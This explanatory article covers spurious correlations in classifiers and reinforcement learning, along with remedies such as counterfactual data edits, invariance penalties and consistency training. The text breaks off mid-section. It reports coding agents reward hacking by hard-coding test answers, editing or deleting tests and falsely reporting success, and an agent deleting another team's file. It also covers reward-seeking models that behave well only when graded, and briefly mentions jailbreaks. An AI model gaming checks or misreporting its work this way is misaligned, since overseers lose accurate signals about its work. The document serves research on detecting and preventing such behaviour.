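# Counterfactual data, invariance methods and domain randomization: can they separate reward from the intended outcome?

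## Why training cannot tell the grader's approval from the intended outcome

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in a model's training data but breaks down where people later use the model. A model that relies on such a pattern can do well on every test its developers run and still perform poorly in use. The problem is best known in classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or reviews into categories. Researchers address it there by editing training examples, penalizing dependence on features that should not matter, giving rare counterexamples more weight, or training across many randomly varied environments.

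Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, has a similar problem. The score usually rises when the program does what its designers want. As long as that holds, a program that has learned to raise the score looks the same as one that has learned to do the work. It is much less clear how much the remedies for classifiers help here, because the unwanted feature is nearly the same thing as the training signal.

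### The classifier that recognized the hospital

The usual example is a medical study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested how well they worked across three hospital systems. The data included 158,323 X-rays, 112,120 of them from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health. Later writers remember the study for one finding, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, summarize as a classifier that learned to tell hospitals apart instead of learning what pneumonia looks like.

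A hypothetical example shows how a classifier can score well by recognizing the hospital instead of the disease. Two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each. Pneumonia appears in 300 of the X-rays from the first, which mostly images very ill inpatients, and in 10 from the second. A classifier that ignores the lungs and rates every X-ray from the first hospital as riskier will rank a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital it does no better than chance, and at a third hospital it has no basis for ranking patients.

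The signs of disease in the lungs are the core feature, a property whose relation to the right answer is the same in training and in use. The hospital is a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. If *y* is the right answer, *c* the core feature and *s* the spurious one, then in a slightly idealized case P(*y* | *c*) stays the same outside the training data, while P(*y* | *s*) may change. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

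In the invented hospitals the two features disagree often enough for a learner to separate them, at least in principle, since 700 X-rays from the first hospital show no pneumonia. Suppose they never disagreed. Training adjusts a network to lower its average error, or loss, over the *n* training examples:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If *s* equals *c* in every example, a network that computes its answer from *s* has exactly the same loss as one that computes it from *c*, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change this. The network learns to use whichever feature it picks up more easily, which may not be the one its designers intended. The same thing happens with agents. One game-playing agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of its training levels.

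Routine testing tends to miss this. Developers often test on examples set aside from the same collection they trained on, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes, so the spurious feature works as well in the test as it did in training. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays were very accurate on sources used in training but performed poorly on new ones. The networks could rely on differences between X-ray machines, for example, or in how patients were positioned.

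### What reinforcement learning reinforces

Reinforcement learning has no answer key. An agent acts in some environment according to a policy, a rule (today usually a neural network) that gives each possible action a probability. One attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an episode. A grader judges the episode, and out comes a number, the reward. The simplest update rule is

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π_θ(τ)

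where θ stands for the network's weights, τ for the episode, π_θ(τ) for the probability that the policy gave to the actions in it, α for a small step size and R for the reward. The gradient term points in whatever direction makes the same actions more likely next time, and R sets how far to move. Practical versions subtract an average reward first, so that worse-than-usual episodes become less likely.

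In this formula, the outcome the designers intended affects the weights only through R. If the model fixed a bug in one episode and hid it in another, and both episodes earned a reward of 1, the formula multiplies both updates by the same number.

When people talk loosely about an agent's "incentives", they conflate the grader, the reward and the intended outcome. The grader is whatever judges an episode in training, such as unit tests, a learned reward model or a person. The reward is the number used to update the weights, whatever produced it. The intended outcome is the result the designers want, whether or not the grader approves. Developers normally use the grader's verdict as the reward, which makes the two look like one thing, but they can also show the agent one grader and compute the reward from another.

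Reward can diverge from the intended outcome even when nothing malfunctions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The developers wanted it to finish the race and assumed that the points the game gave for hitting targets along the route would track its progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and ramming other boats, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

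The boat agent was reward hacking, which means getting high reward by a route that does not achieve the intended outcome. It was presumably not reward-seeking, which means choosing behavior based on what one believes the grader rewards, because it had no beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a coding model that reward hacks out of habit by marking difficult tests as "skip". A reward-seeking model, by contrast, may behave impeccably as long as it expects good behavior to be rewarded.

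### A coding agent and four kinds of episode

Suppose we ask a language model that can edit files and run commands to write a function that returns the number of days in a given month of a given year. The grader is a set of visible unit tests, which call the function on chosen inputs and compare each result with an expected value. The expected values are 31 for January 2023, 30 for April 2023 and 28 for February 2023. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The intended outcome is a function that works for any month and year, including leap years.

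Each episode lands in one of four cells:

| | The program works | The program does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | An honest solution | The agent hard-coded the three expected values, or edited the test file |
| Tests fail | The function is right and a test is wrong: it expects 28 days for February 2024 | An ordinary failed attempt |

In ordinary training, tests almost always pass when the program works and fail when it doesn't, because developers write tests to catch broken programs and the tests usually do. Suppose that of 1,000 episodes, 600 end with passing tests and a working program, 390 with failing tests and a broken program, 8 with passing tests and a broken program, and 2 with failing tests and a working program. Tests and outcome then agree in 99% of episodes, so the reward gives the agent almost no reason to learn to aim for one over the other.

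The other ten episodes reinforce the wrong behavior, unlike the counterexamples available to the X-ray classifier. An X-ray's label is supposed to record the disease, so a healthy patient at the high-pneumonia hospital counts against the hospital shortcut, and a researcher can weaken the shortcut by finding more such patients. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward records the grader's verdict. The eight broken programs that pass the tests each earn a 1, so the update makes whatever produced them more likely, while the two correct functions earn nothing. Collecting more episodes like these with the same grader would train the coding agent to cheat.

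A decorrelated episode is a training episode from one of the two cells where the test results don't match the program's correctness, with the reward based on a trusted check of the outcome. Adding such episodes addresses both the scarcity of these cases and the way they are rewarded. In the calendar task, the designers could plant the faulty test that expects 28 days for February 2024 and base the reward on a hidden check that expects 29. An agent that changes its function to pass the visible test would then get no reward. Alternatively, they could leave the visible tests so thin that three memorized values pass, and give the reward only if the function also gets other months right. This second design is weaker in one respect, because a correct function passes both checks, so the grader's result differs from the outcome only when the agent memorizes the values.

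Trusted checks take more resources than the ordinary grader, so developers do not use them everywhere, and it is not obvious which checks to trust. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where agents could easily hard-code test cases or edit the test files. It compared three ways of detecting this behavior with each other and with human review: held-out unit tests, a language model judge, and detection of edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Efroni (2026) argues that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead embeds hacks in the tasks that a program can detect automatically. This makes detection dependable for the embedded hacks but does not address hacks that nobody thought to embed.

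### How often agents cheat now

Some current models seldom cheat, while others cheat most of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark with 25 scenarios and 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the exact order of the models that cheat least is uncertain, but they are far too narrow to explain a spread from 1% to 60%.

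Gray Swan's idea of cheating includes both broken programs that pass their tests and agents that cross a boundary they should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent told to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is closer to the coding example. It reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Some agents were told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of these, 33% cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to copy. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. An instruction like that all but tells agents to target the grader, so 33% is a poor estimate of the everyday rate.

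Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It deleted a test that kept failing, acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning, and then reported with a green check mark that the tests had been converted.

Published rates may well be too low, because they count only the cheating that was detected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and actions can miss cases. Rates also depend on how hard the task is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models with near-zero rates on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, which suggests that their training suppresses cheating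 only when they can find an honest solution. Agents may also cheat when told not to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that ignored such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

Repairing the grader instead of using decorrelated episodes can reduce exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, simple hardening of the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, from about 6.5% to about 0.8%, without reducing task success. But a better grader also makes approval and the intended outcome agree more often, so the agent has even less evidence about which of the two to pursue. Højmark and colleagues, who measured growing reward-seeking over the training of OpenAI's o3, argue that even under a perfect grader, a model could go wrong in situations where grading is absent or no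 longer influences its behavior.

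## Editing examples so that only the relevant feature changes

When two features agree in almost all the training data, developers can write examples in which they differ. In counterfactual augmentation, they add copies of training examples with only one property changed. An ideal edit to one of the pneumonia X-rays would remove the signs of pneumonia without altering anything that reveals the hospital. Much of the work on the method concerns text, because sentences are fairly easy to edit this way and X-rays are hard.

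Counterfactual editing differs from the long-standing practice of adding rotated or rescaled copies of images to a classifier's training data. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* that rotating or scaling an image cannot separate an object's color from its shape. If the handwritten digit 1 nearly always appears in white on a green background, a rotated 1 is still white on green. Even a collage of patches from several images keeps the usual colors and shapes together within each patch. Breaking the correlation requires producing images of a 1 in other colors.

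Recoloring the digit changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. An editor can also change the core feature and the label together and leave the spurious feature unchanged. The best-known study of the method did this with film reviews.

### Rewriting film reviews

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used IMDb film reviews, which a classifier has to sort into positive and negative. They dropped the longest 20%, drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative, and hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite them. Workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

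Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks, the researchers read all the revisions, rejected about 2% and randomly chose one accepted revision per review. They accepted neither revision for 60 reviews, which left 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it. The whole project, including a similar set of edits for another task, cost $10,778.14.

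The method works because workers leave alone anything that doesn't affect the verdict. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 original reviews, 70 of them negative and 30 positive. A classifier trained on these learns to treat the word as evidence of a negative review. The workers reverse all 100 verdicts but have no reason to remove the word, so it appears in 30 negative and 70 positive copies. In the combined data it appears in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts the verdict. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand that "horror" is a spurious feature. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" and "romantic" were among the strongest predictors for linear models trained on only the original or only the edited reviews, but stopped being predictive when the models were trained on both.

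The table shows the percentage of reviews that two of their models each classified correctly. The linear model, a support vector machine, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. BERT is a neural network that had already learned from a large body of general text.

| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
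|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The linear model trained only on original reviews did no better than chance on edited ones. Adding the edits to its training data raised its accuracy to 87.3%, while doubling the number of originals raised it to only 54.3%, so the gain did not come from having more data. BERT trained only on originals lost much less accuracy on edited reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its earlier training may have included text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. On original reviews, each model trained with the edits scored less than two points below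 the same model trained on 3,400 originals.

The scores on edited reviews somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. As a better test, Kaushik and colleagues used Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews to compare five kinds of model, each trained on either 3,400 original reviews or a mix of 3,400 original and edited ones. Models trained on the mix were more accurate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

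### Can a model recognize the edits?

A model trained on both original and edited reviews might also learn a separate rule for each. Kaushik and colleagues worried about this and trained models to tell the two apart. BERT did so with 77.3% accuracy and the linear model with 67.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is enough for a shortcut to remain partly useful. In the invented example, 70% of the originals containing "horror" are negative, compared with 30% of the edited copies containing it. A model that cannot tell originals from edits gains nothing from the word. A model that recognizes a review's origin 77.3% of the time can read "horror" as negative in apparent originals and positive in apparent edits, and it will be right about 61% of the time. In use, where nearly every review looks like an original, it would still treat "horror" as a bad sign. BERT's better scores on Amazon,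 Twitter and Yelp suggest that it mostly did not learn this strategy, but a more capable model would presumably spot more of the edits. Agents that act differently in recognizable episodes pose the same problem.

### When the edits miss part of the core feature

"The core feature" is usually several features. A reviewer can express disappointment through an adjective, a star rating or sarcasm, and a hurried editor may always change only the adjective. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) used a simple linear model to work out the effect of such incomplete edits.

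In the smallest version of their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learner sees two numbers, a core feature *c* and a spurious feature *s*:

c = y + noise, s = y + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. The learner predicts *y* as a weighted sum of *c* and *s*, using the weights that minimize the average squared error. In the original data the two features are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of 1/3. The predictor that Joshi and He call invariant gives *c* a weight of 1/2 and *s* a weight of 0.

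A perfect edit changes *c* to a value typical of the opposite label, flips the label, and leaves *s* unchanged. The product of the label and the spurious feature averages +1 in the originals and −1 in the edited copies, so it averages zero in the combined data. The correlation between *c* and *s* cancels the same way. Least squares then gives *c* a weight of 1/2 and *s* a weight of 0, which is the invariant predictor.

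Now suppose there are two core features, *c₁* and *c₂*, and the editors change only *c₁*. In every edited copy, *c₂* keeps the value that went with the old label. Its product with the label then averages zero over the combined data, as does the product for *s*, so the learner gives both *c₂* and *s* a weight of zero. Joshi and He illustrate this with a sentence about two children who are eating. If editors only change "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to rely on verbs and may miss that "three children" contradicts "two children". A model trained without any edits might have learned to use the number.

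Their Proposition 1 says when incomplete edits do more harm than good. It measures a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the invariant predictor's, on test data in which the spurious feature has become pure noise. The core features together carry as much signal as the spurious one did in training, and *m* is the share of the core signal that the edits touch. (Formally, *m* is the squared length of the edited features' mean, and the squared length for all core features together is 1.) According to the proposition, a model trained with incomplete edits has a larger error than a model trained with none if

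m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

In words, editing is worse than doing nothing unless the edits cover more than about three quarters of what makes the label true.

The published threshold is too high because the proof in the appendix drops a term for the correlation between edited and unedited core features. With that term restored, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)), where m is the share of the core signal that the edits change. The error without edits is 1/6, so the threshold is m = 1/2. Edits that change a quarter of the core signal give an error of 0.30, against 0.17 for no edits, and edits that change three quarters give 0.07. The threshold also depends on how badly the spurious feature misleads in use. If it predicts the wrong answer as strongly as it predicted the right one in training, instead of turning into noise, the threshold falls to 1/8. The exact figure therefore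 matters little, but edits do teach the learner to disregard everything the editors left unchanged, including features that matter.

### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He then looked for this effect in real data. Besides film reviews, Kaushik and colleagues had also edited examples for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The originals came from SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a more heavily pretrained relative of BERT, on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table gives the accuracy in percent on each type of edit.

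| Training edits | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions did better than the comparison model on new insertions but 14 points worse on negation. Training on phrase replacements carried over best to other types of edit, probably because replacing a phrase covers much of what the other edits do. The pattern was weaker in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. Training on word replacements there beat the unedited baseline on every type of edit, while training on negation did slightly worse than the baseline on replaced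 words and phrases.

Two results from Joshi and He suggest remedies. When they kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from other kinds of text. When edited examples made up only 10% of a set of 7,000, training on one type of edit no longer did much harm to accuracy on the others, because the model could still learn the remaining core features from the unedited examples. However, the benefit on the matching type also shrank.

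### Edited data against ordinary data

Kaushik and colleagues had already found a less favorable result for inference than for reviews. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 73.5% on original test pairs, compared with 77.8% for BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs. On test pairs with an edited premise, the model trained mostly on edited pairs did much better than the other, 64.6% to 44.6%, but those test pairs came from the same editing project as its edited training pairs.

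Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on edited pairs improves performance on inference examples from another dataset. They trained RoBERTa separately on 8,300 pairs made up of 1,700 originals and workers' edits of them, on random samples of 8,300 unedited pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested each model on MNLI. Training on the set with edits gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of unedited pairs. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

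They also found a likely cause, which is that the edited set was less varied. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set, because an edited copy mostly repeats its original. Minimal editing isolates the feature that matters, but each copy adds little else.

Editing may have worked better for film reviews because sentiment rests on a fairly limited set of cues, most of which several hundred editors will eventually find, whereas almost any word can decide whether one sentence implies another. Joshi and He's results on dataset size fit this explanation. For inference, edited data beat unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. After that its benefit leveled off, as though the workers had run out of new kinds of edit. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's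 from 73.8% to 70.0%.

### New shortcuts from the editors' habits

Editors can also introduce new spurious features. The easiest way to make a sentence contradict another is to add "not", and models trained on SNLI already tend to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that the edits further increased the share of contradictions among examples with a negation word. On a test that appends the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, accuracy fell from 57.5% after training on unedited data to 49.6% after training on edited data. On natural examples where a negation word appears without a contradiction, it fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness, and in their tests models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

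The minimal edits strengthened a second bias in the data, which is that a premise containing nearly all the words of the hypothesis usually implies it. The effect on the models is harder to judge, because those trained with and without the edits both scored below 10% on the test designed to expose this bias.

Showing editors related text may help. In *CORE* (2022), human editors who saw related sentences retrieved from other text relied less on negation and antonyms. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. It used a language model to write a new review with the opposite verdict, and required the new review to mention the same things as the original, such as the film's plot devices. Classifiers trained with these rewrites beat those trained with automatic minimal edits on nearly every test. They also beat those trained with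 the human edits on most reviews from other sources.

### Edits that fail

An edit is useful only if it changes the right answer. Howard and colleagues show two automatic edits that fail. One deletes a word from a positive review and leaves the verdict unclear. The other replaces "amazing" with "unimpressive" in a scathing review, which stays scathing. Both edited reviews enter the training data with the opposite label, so the model learns something false.

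Edits to the spurious feature can go wrong too. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating, then tested classifiers on reviews without this correlation. A classifier trained on the selected reviews alone got 64% right. When a language model wrote additional reviews, accuracy fell to 62%. When it instead rewrote each review in the style of a comparable one that differed in whether it mentioned food, accuracy rose to 75%. In a simulation, Feder and colleagues corrupted the edits, which did more damage the stronger the spurious correlation was. But the edits did worse than giving rare examples more weight only when the corruption was severe.

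In most recent work, language models do the editing. *COFFEQA* (2026) traces the move from human editors to purpose-built text generators and then to prompted language models. The quality of the edits depends heavily on whether the editing model can do the task itself. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023), edits by GPT-3.5 raised the accuracy of smaller models by about 11 points on sentiment, which GPT-3.5 handled well, but lowered it by 4 points on identifying relations between named entities, which GPT-3.5 handled badly.

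Newer models have not removed the difficulty. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit examples in six languages. The edits changed a classifier's answer in 34% to 51% of inference examples and in 73% to 92% of examples that asked for a text's topic. But the topic edits often changed the classifier's answer without changing the correct one, which produces mislabeled training examples. The models also relied on the word "not", much as human editors had. When the researchers trained one classifier on all six languages, the edits raised its accuracy on English inference by 1 to 2 points and lowered it on Swahili inference by 1 to 4 points.

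In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the editing model to prefer small edits that change its own answer. Average accuracy on two classification datasets fell by 0.7 and 1.7 points with ordinary prompted edits, but rose by 0.6 and 0.4 points with the trained editor's edits. These gains are small enough to be noise.

Filtering has produced a bigger improvement. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched SNLI for phrases that give the label away. For instance, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises, but not the hypotheses, so that each of these phrases appeared equally often with different labels. Two language models judged every edit, and only those both approved went into the data. A small classifier got both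 members of a pair right 63.5% of the time before training on this data and 81.0% afterwards. Training on the pairs alone lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples by 5.3 points. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, redrawn on each pass through the data, cut that loss to 1.0 point without reducing robustness. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the 81.0% is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle other kinds of edit.

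*CoBA* (2025) targets several biases at once instead of making minimal edits that flip the label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) edits the preference data used to train reward models.

### Different ways for a test to be wrong

Decorrelated episodes for the coding agent can be as one-sided as edited sentences. Suppose every such episode contains the kind of fault planted in the calendar task, a test whose expected value contradicts the task description. An agent can then earn full reward in these episodes by making the tests pass except where an expected value is plainly wrong. It could do this and still hard-code answers when the tests cover few cases, or edit the test file. The agent has learned about wrong expected values, much as RoBERTa learned about insertions. If every failing test in the decorrelated episodes is faulty, the agent may even learn to dismiss failing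 tests in general, including those that reveal a real bug.

Mixing in unedited episodes is less of a safeguard here than mixing in unedited sentence pairs was for Joshi and He. Their unedited pairs had correct labels, so those pairs taught the model about core features that the edits had missed. But an unedited coding episode rewards the agent whenever the visible tests pass, even if the agent cheated.

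The designers would therefore want many kinds of mismatch, such as wrong expected values, tests too thin to catch memorized answers, test files that the agent can edit, and tests that reject a correct program for its formatting. They would also want to vary incidental details such as the faulty test's position in the file. If it always came last, the agent could learn to ignore the last test. As with edited sentences, some planted faults will not be real faults, especially if a language model writes them, and the agent would then earn reward for failing a valid test. The designers can easily check wrong expected values by running a program known to be correct, which should fail the visible test and pass the hidden one.

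Results from small text classifiers may not fully apply to today's much larger models, which may generalize more broadly from a single kind of fault. Designers can test this by leaving one kind of fault out of training. Suppose the only faults an agent saw in training were tests with wrong expected values. If it also declines to edit a test file when doing so would increase its reward, it has learned something more general than how to spot a bad test.

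## Penalizing answers that change with an irrelevant factor

Counterfactual augmentation requires someone to write the edited examples. Nobody can easily redraw an X-ray as it would have looked at another hospital, but developers usually know which hospital it came from. If every example has such a label, they can penalize the model during training when its answers vary with the label, without editing the data. This is an invariance method, a type of training that penalizes or forbids dependence on a factor that should not matter.

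### What an invariant model looks like in ordinary data

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) gave the goal a precise definition. Let X be the input, Y the right answer, f(X) the model's prediction and Z the factor that should not influence it. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

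f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

If Z is the hospital where an X-ray is taken, the model must make the same prediction for a patient at either hospital. Developers can't check this on ordinary data, because each input exists in only one version. A patient X-rayed at the first hospital has no matching X-ray from the second.

Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what statistical pattern an invariant model must show in the available data. The pattern depends on whether the right answer causes the input or the other way around.

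Predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review is an anti-causal problem, because the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. Suppose the genre should not matter, so that replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant leaves the prediction alone. If comedies get better ratings than horror films in the data, even an invariant model will predict more good ratings for comedies. But among reviews with the same rating, its predictions should be distributed the same way in every genre:

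f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Here ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given".

Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get is a causal problem, because people read the text and then vote. Suppose Z is the review's sentiment. Sentiment and votes may be correlated for an irrelevant reason, for example because books get more positive reviews and book buyers vote more often. An invariant model uses only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect. If those parts are unrelated to sentiment, the predictions are too:

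f(X) ⊥ Z

This independence disappears if we compare only reviews with the same number of votes. A negative review that got many votes probably didn't get them by being about a book, so it is likely to be better written than a positive review with as many votes. An invariant model would rightly score it higher. (If the correlation comes from how someone selected the data, and not from a common cause, the condition for film ratings can apply to causal problems as well.)

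### Two penalties, and what the wrong one does

To turn these conditions into penalties, Veitch and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, b and b′ are independent draws from Q, and k measures how similar two values are. If the two distributions are the same, draws from different distributions are as similar as draws from one, and the distance is zero. When Y and Z each take two values, the penalties are:

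- Marginal: the MMD between the predictions for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1.
- Conditional: the same distance computed separately among examples with Y = 0 and those with Y = 1, then added up.

Training minimizes the usual loss plus λ times one of the penalties, where λ sets its strength.

The wrong penalty can reward a model for using the factor it was meant to ignore. Suppose 70 of 100 comedy reviews are positive, but only 30 of 100 horror reviews are. A perfect model reproduces these rates, and the marginal penalty is above zero because they differ. To bring the penalty to zero, the model has to label equally many reviews positive in each genre, which means at least 40 mistakes in the 200 reviews. To make only 40, it has to use the genre, for instance by labeling 40 negative horror reviews positive while classifying every comedy review correctly. If it ignores the genre, it can bring the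 penalty to zero only by making predictions unrelated to the rating.

Even the right penalty can discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Length then depends on sentiment but also affects the votes, and a model that is invariant to sentiment can't use it. The analysis also assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by Z are statistically unrelated to it. When the two share a common cause, for example if product type influences both topic and sentiment, the penalty removes more than it should.

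A penalty of zero doesn't prove invariance either, because the penalties compare whole distributions, while counterfactual invariance must hold for each example. For instance, a model could call a comedy good if its review has an even number of words, and a horror film good if the number is odd. About half the reviews of each genre would come out as good whatever their true rating, so both penalties would be near zero. Yet changing the genre without changing the word count would flip every prediction.

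### Results on product reviews

The penalties nonetheless worked fairly well. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict the scores of Amazon clothing reviews after altering the words "the" and "a" to encode a random label. The label matched the score in only 30% of training reviews, so a model could gain accuracy by predicting the opposite of the label. When the researchers swapped the altered words, the best model with the conditional penalty, which suits this anti-causal problem, changed its answer on 1.4% of reviews. With the marginal penalty, the rate was never below 2.8%, and strong versions of the penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

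They then used real sentiment as Z and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty made the models less sensitive to the swaps when they predicted helpful votes, but more sensitive when they predicted whether a product was tagged "Clothing". The second task is anti-causal, so this result is much as the film example would suggest.

The matching penalty also helped when the spurious correlation changed. Sentiment and the label agreed in 30% of training examples, and the researchers varied this share in the test data. When the two agreed in 80% of test examples, the helpfulness model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy as the correlation changed, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

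On MNLI, where negation words wrongly suggest a contradiction, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty didn't help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same answer.

These methods all need some examples in which the two features disagree. Suppose developers want a model to judge whether a program works without being influenced by the visible test results. In the 1,000 invented coding episodes from earlier, the conditional penalty would compare 600 working programs that passed the tests with 2 working programs that failed them. If tests and outcome always agreed, the conditional penalty would have nothing to compare, and the marginal penalty would penalize the model for telling working programs from broken ones.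 Invariant risk minimization, which compares several training environments, doesn't need a label for Z, but it needs the environments to differ.

### Training a language model to ignore a cue

With language models, developers can often observe the missing counterfactual by adding a sentence to a prompt, or deleting one, and running the model on both versions. Consistency training uses such pairs to teach a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue.

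Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means adopting a user's wrong answer, and a jailbreak is text that gets a model to fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's own answer to a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. It then adds a cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A", and fine-tunes the model to give the recorded answer anyway.

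Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. It minimizes the average squared distance between the activations on the cued prompt and those that the original model had on the clean one:

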